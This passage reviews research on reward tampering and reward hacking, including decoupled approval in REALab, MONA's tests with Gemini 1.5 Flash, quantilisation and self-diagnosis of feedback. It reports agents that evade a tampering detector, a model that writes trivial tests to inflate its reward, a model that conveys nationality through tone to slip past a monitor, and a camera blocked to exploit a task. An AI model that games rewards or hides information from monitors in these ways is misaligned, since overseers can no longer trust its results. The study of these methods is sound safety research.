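The main experiments used REALab, the simulation in which the distance between two movable blocks represents the feedback. The agent could collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the reported feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

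| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, which the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

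Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. With decoupled approval, a policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering, so the 6% of tampering that remained was probably accidental. The ratings contained no penalty for tampering, which means the method worked without a supervisor who could recognise tampering.

The detector did much worse. It had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent, but an agent trained with the detector as a penalty learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

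These results show that the method can work under favourable conditions. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, not a person, and it rated queries over roughly 100 million steps. Each result is an average of only two runs.

### Why the agent must be short-sighted

Decoupling protects the current rating, but an action can also affect later ones. If the trainer credited each action with the ratings that followed it, an agent that moved REALab's base block would earn inflated ratings for the rest of the episode. Decoupled approval therefore uses only the current rating. The agent can still learn to pursue distant goals because the supervisor considers long-term consequences.

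Much of the improvement in the table comes from short-sightedness. The agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered in 18% to 26% of episodes, compared with 78% under standard training. They went after the apples and tampered when their route took them past a block, but they had no incentive to seek one out.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied short-sighted training to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and all later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

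reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. For example, a model might write easy tests so that its program will pass them. MONA doesn't credit the test-writing step with the program's success, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

MONA rates the action the agent actually takes, so it resembles the approval agents that don't use decoupling. Like them, it still rewards an exploit that takes a single step.

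### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards for each step. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. A fixed model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, such as sets in which every answer was the same, so the measured reward was high but the programs did badly on held-out tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs.

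In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. In the invented data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

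The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still conveyed nationality through tone. The team thinks the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for neural-network agents from the original team's published data. The ordinary agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent exploited the camera 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

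### What foresight costs

A MONA agent has no incentive to learn a long-term strategy whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't approve of it.

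How much performance MONA gives up depends on how good the overseer is. If the overseer has perfect foresight, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the overseer's approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the models of the time didn't need MONA and that developers should first improve their monitoring.

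Approval must also be based on a prediction rather than on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan test, a frozen model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the result determined the approval for the rewriting step. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. An overseer who approves whatever leads to high reward can therefore restore the incentive that short-sightedness removed.

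Heath tested approval from imperfect, learned overseers in Camera Dropbox. Two classifiers estimated the chances that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to an exploit, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether exploits would return if the agent became competent.

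### Choosing at random among good options

When no supervisor can rate actions and the learner has only the reported reward, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. The learner visits every state, picks one at random from those with a reported reward of at least a threshold δ, and stays there. The risk of settling in a corrupt state depends on how common such states are among the states that meet the threshold.

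The guarantee has a short derivation. Let |S| be the number of states and q the maximum number that are corrupt.

1. Assume that high rewards are plentiful, so that at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a reported reward of δ or more. The learner then has at least (1 − δ)|S| candidates.
2. At most q of these are corrupt. In the worst case, those have a true reward of 0 and the rest have a true reward of exactly δ.
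3. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).
4. Raising δ makes the sound candidates more valuable but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|).

Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 1 state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, the learner has at least 32 candidates, and its regret is at most about 0.06. Under similar conditions, the Bayesian learner could lose nearly 1 per step. The bound on regret rises to 0.53 when 10% of states are corrupt and to 0.91 when half are, as in the earlier example where the agent could displace REALab's base block.

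In the simulation with 25 tiles, the quantilising learner did poorly when high rewards were scarce. With one corrupt tile, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8 and a guaranteed average true reward of at least 0.64. The learner averaged 0.77 with four goal tiles, where Q-learning had earned almost nothing, but only 0.05 with one goal tile. In that case the other 23 tiles had a reward of 0.1, so the assumption of plentiful high rewards was badly wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised the average to 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, as one would expect when so much depends on a single random choice.

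Most real tasks don't let an agent collect reward by staying in one place. Choosing at random among high-reward strategies isn't an adequate substitute, because many of them might get their reward from the same state. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that chooses among strategies whose rewards come from different states, but its guarantee is often weak, and they consider it too demanding to use in practice.

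Some language-model methods also avoid fully trusting the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the one that a reward model scores highest is chosen. It lowers the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tries to keep the policy where the reward model's predictions are valid. These precautions should help when unusual answers get inflated scores, but they would probably help less with a common mistake that the reward model confidently gives a high score.

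### Can a learner diagnose its own feedback?

*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a learner can recognise unreliable feedback by how it affects learning. Its method, self-diagnosis, tracks how much the policy changes between updates, how consistently the policy prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. Every 1,000 steps, the method uses these signals to give each experience a trust weight between 0 and 1. Experiences with low weights influence training less.

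The team tested self-diagnosis on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, replacing rewards with random numbers 30% of the time. Over five runs, self-diagnosis raised the average return from 805 to 854 and the worst result from 383 to 634. The standard deviations were above 100, so the difference in averages could be due to chance. When the random rewards occurred only in certain states, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914. But random rewards don't consistently favor the same wrong behavior, and they are likely to cause the erratic learning that the method is meant to detect.

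A third test, which reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training, seems to address consistently false rewards. Trust was low during this period and recovered after the true rewards returned. However, a learner given reversed rewards gets exactly the same rewards as one given correct rewards for the opposite task. It would learn the same way in both cases, so its trust would be equally low even if the rewards were correct.

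The No Free Lunch theorem applies for the same reason. A learner's internal signals depend only on its history and its own random choices, so the learner can't use them to tell which of two mirror worlds it is in.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the theorem by assuming that reliable and unreliable feedback leave different traces in the learning process. This rules out the pairs of worlds on which the proof depends. The assumption is reasonable for a sensor that fails intermittently, but not for the shower sensor, because a constant reading of 1 would probably produce a stable policy and therefore a high trust weight. The team does not claim that self-diagnosis works against adaptive deception.

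They also trained a ten-class classifier with some labels systematically wrong for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps. Its accuracy later recovered to about 98%, but its uncertainty had fallen early and stayed low, which they interpret as lasting damage. Uncertainty separated the mislabelled phase from the clean one with an AUROC of 0.81. But classifiers normally become less uncertain as they train, so this score may partly reflect the difference between early and late training.

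### From grid worlds to language models

When a language model answers a single question, the answer itself misleads the judge, because the model usually has no chance to tamper with the rating channel before the judge reads it. A convincing mistake raises only its own rating, so it is a self-aggrandizing action, which the guarantee for decoupled approval doesn't cover. Asking the judge about a second answer wouldn't help, because the judge would have to read that one too.

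Decoupling looks more useful for agents that run commands. Suppose an agent can run a command that adds points to every score a grader records. The trainer could sample a second command, have a judge rate it without running it, and update the policy only on that rating. The added points would raise the rating equally whichever second command was sampled, so they would cancel out. But the judge would have to work out what the second command would have done, which may be hard late in a long task.

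The case is harder when one network supplies both the action and the approval. A general tendency to give high grades would cancel out, just as adding a point to every answer left the ranking unchanged in self-rewarding training. As in the ignored-grade condition, the model would have no direct incentive to give higher grades, because the trainer would reinforce the query and not the grade. But a bias toward long answers, or a mistake the network makes both when answering and when judging, raises the grades of some queries more than others. Sampling the two actions independently doesn't remove these errors, because the same parameters produce the queries and the grades.

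MONA's programming experiment partly separated the policy from its approver. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model the policy started from, scored the tests. Training couldn't make this approver more lenient, and the two-step exploit disappeared even though the policy and approver started as the same model. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate its approver within a single step. Zhou's experiments show how that can happen. As a model learned to pass a judge, its answers also became more convincing to a frozen copy of that judge.

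*DeepInnovator* (2026) uses one model to comment on a research agent's draft and another to judge whether the agent's revision improves it. The comments don't count toward the reward, so the agent can't raise its reward by getting favorable ones. *DeepInnovator* presents this as a way to block common forms of reward hacking, but the second model still judges the revised text, and the agent can learn to write what that model scores highly.
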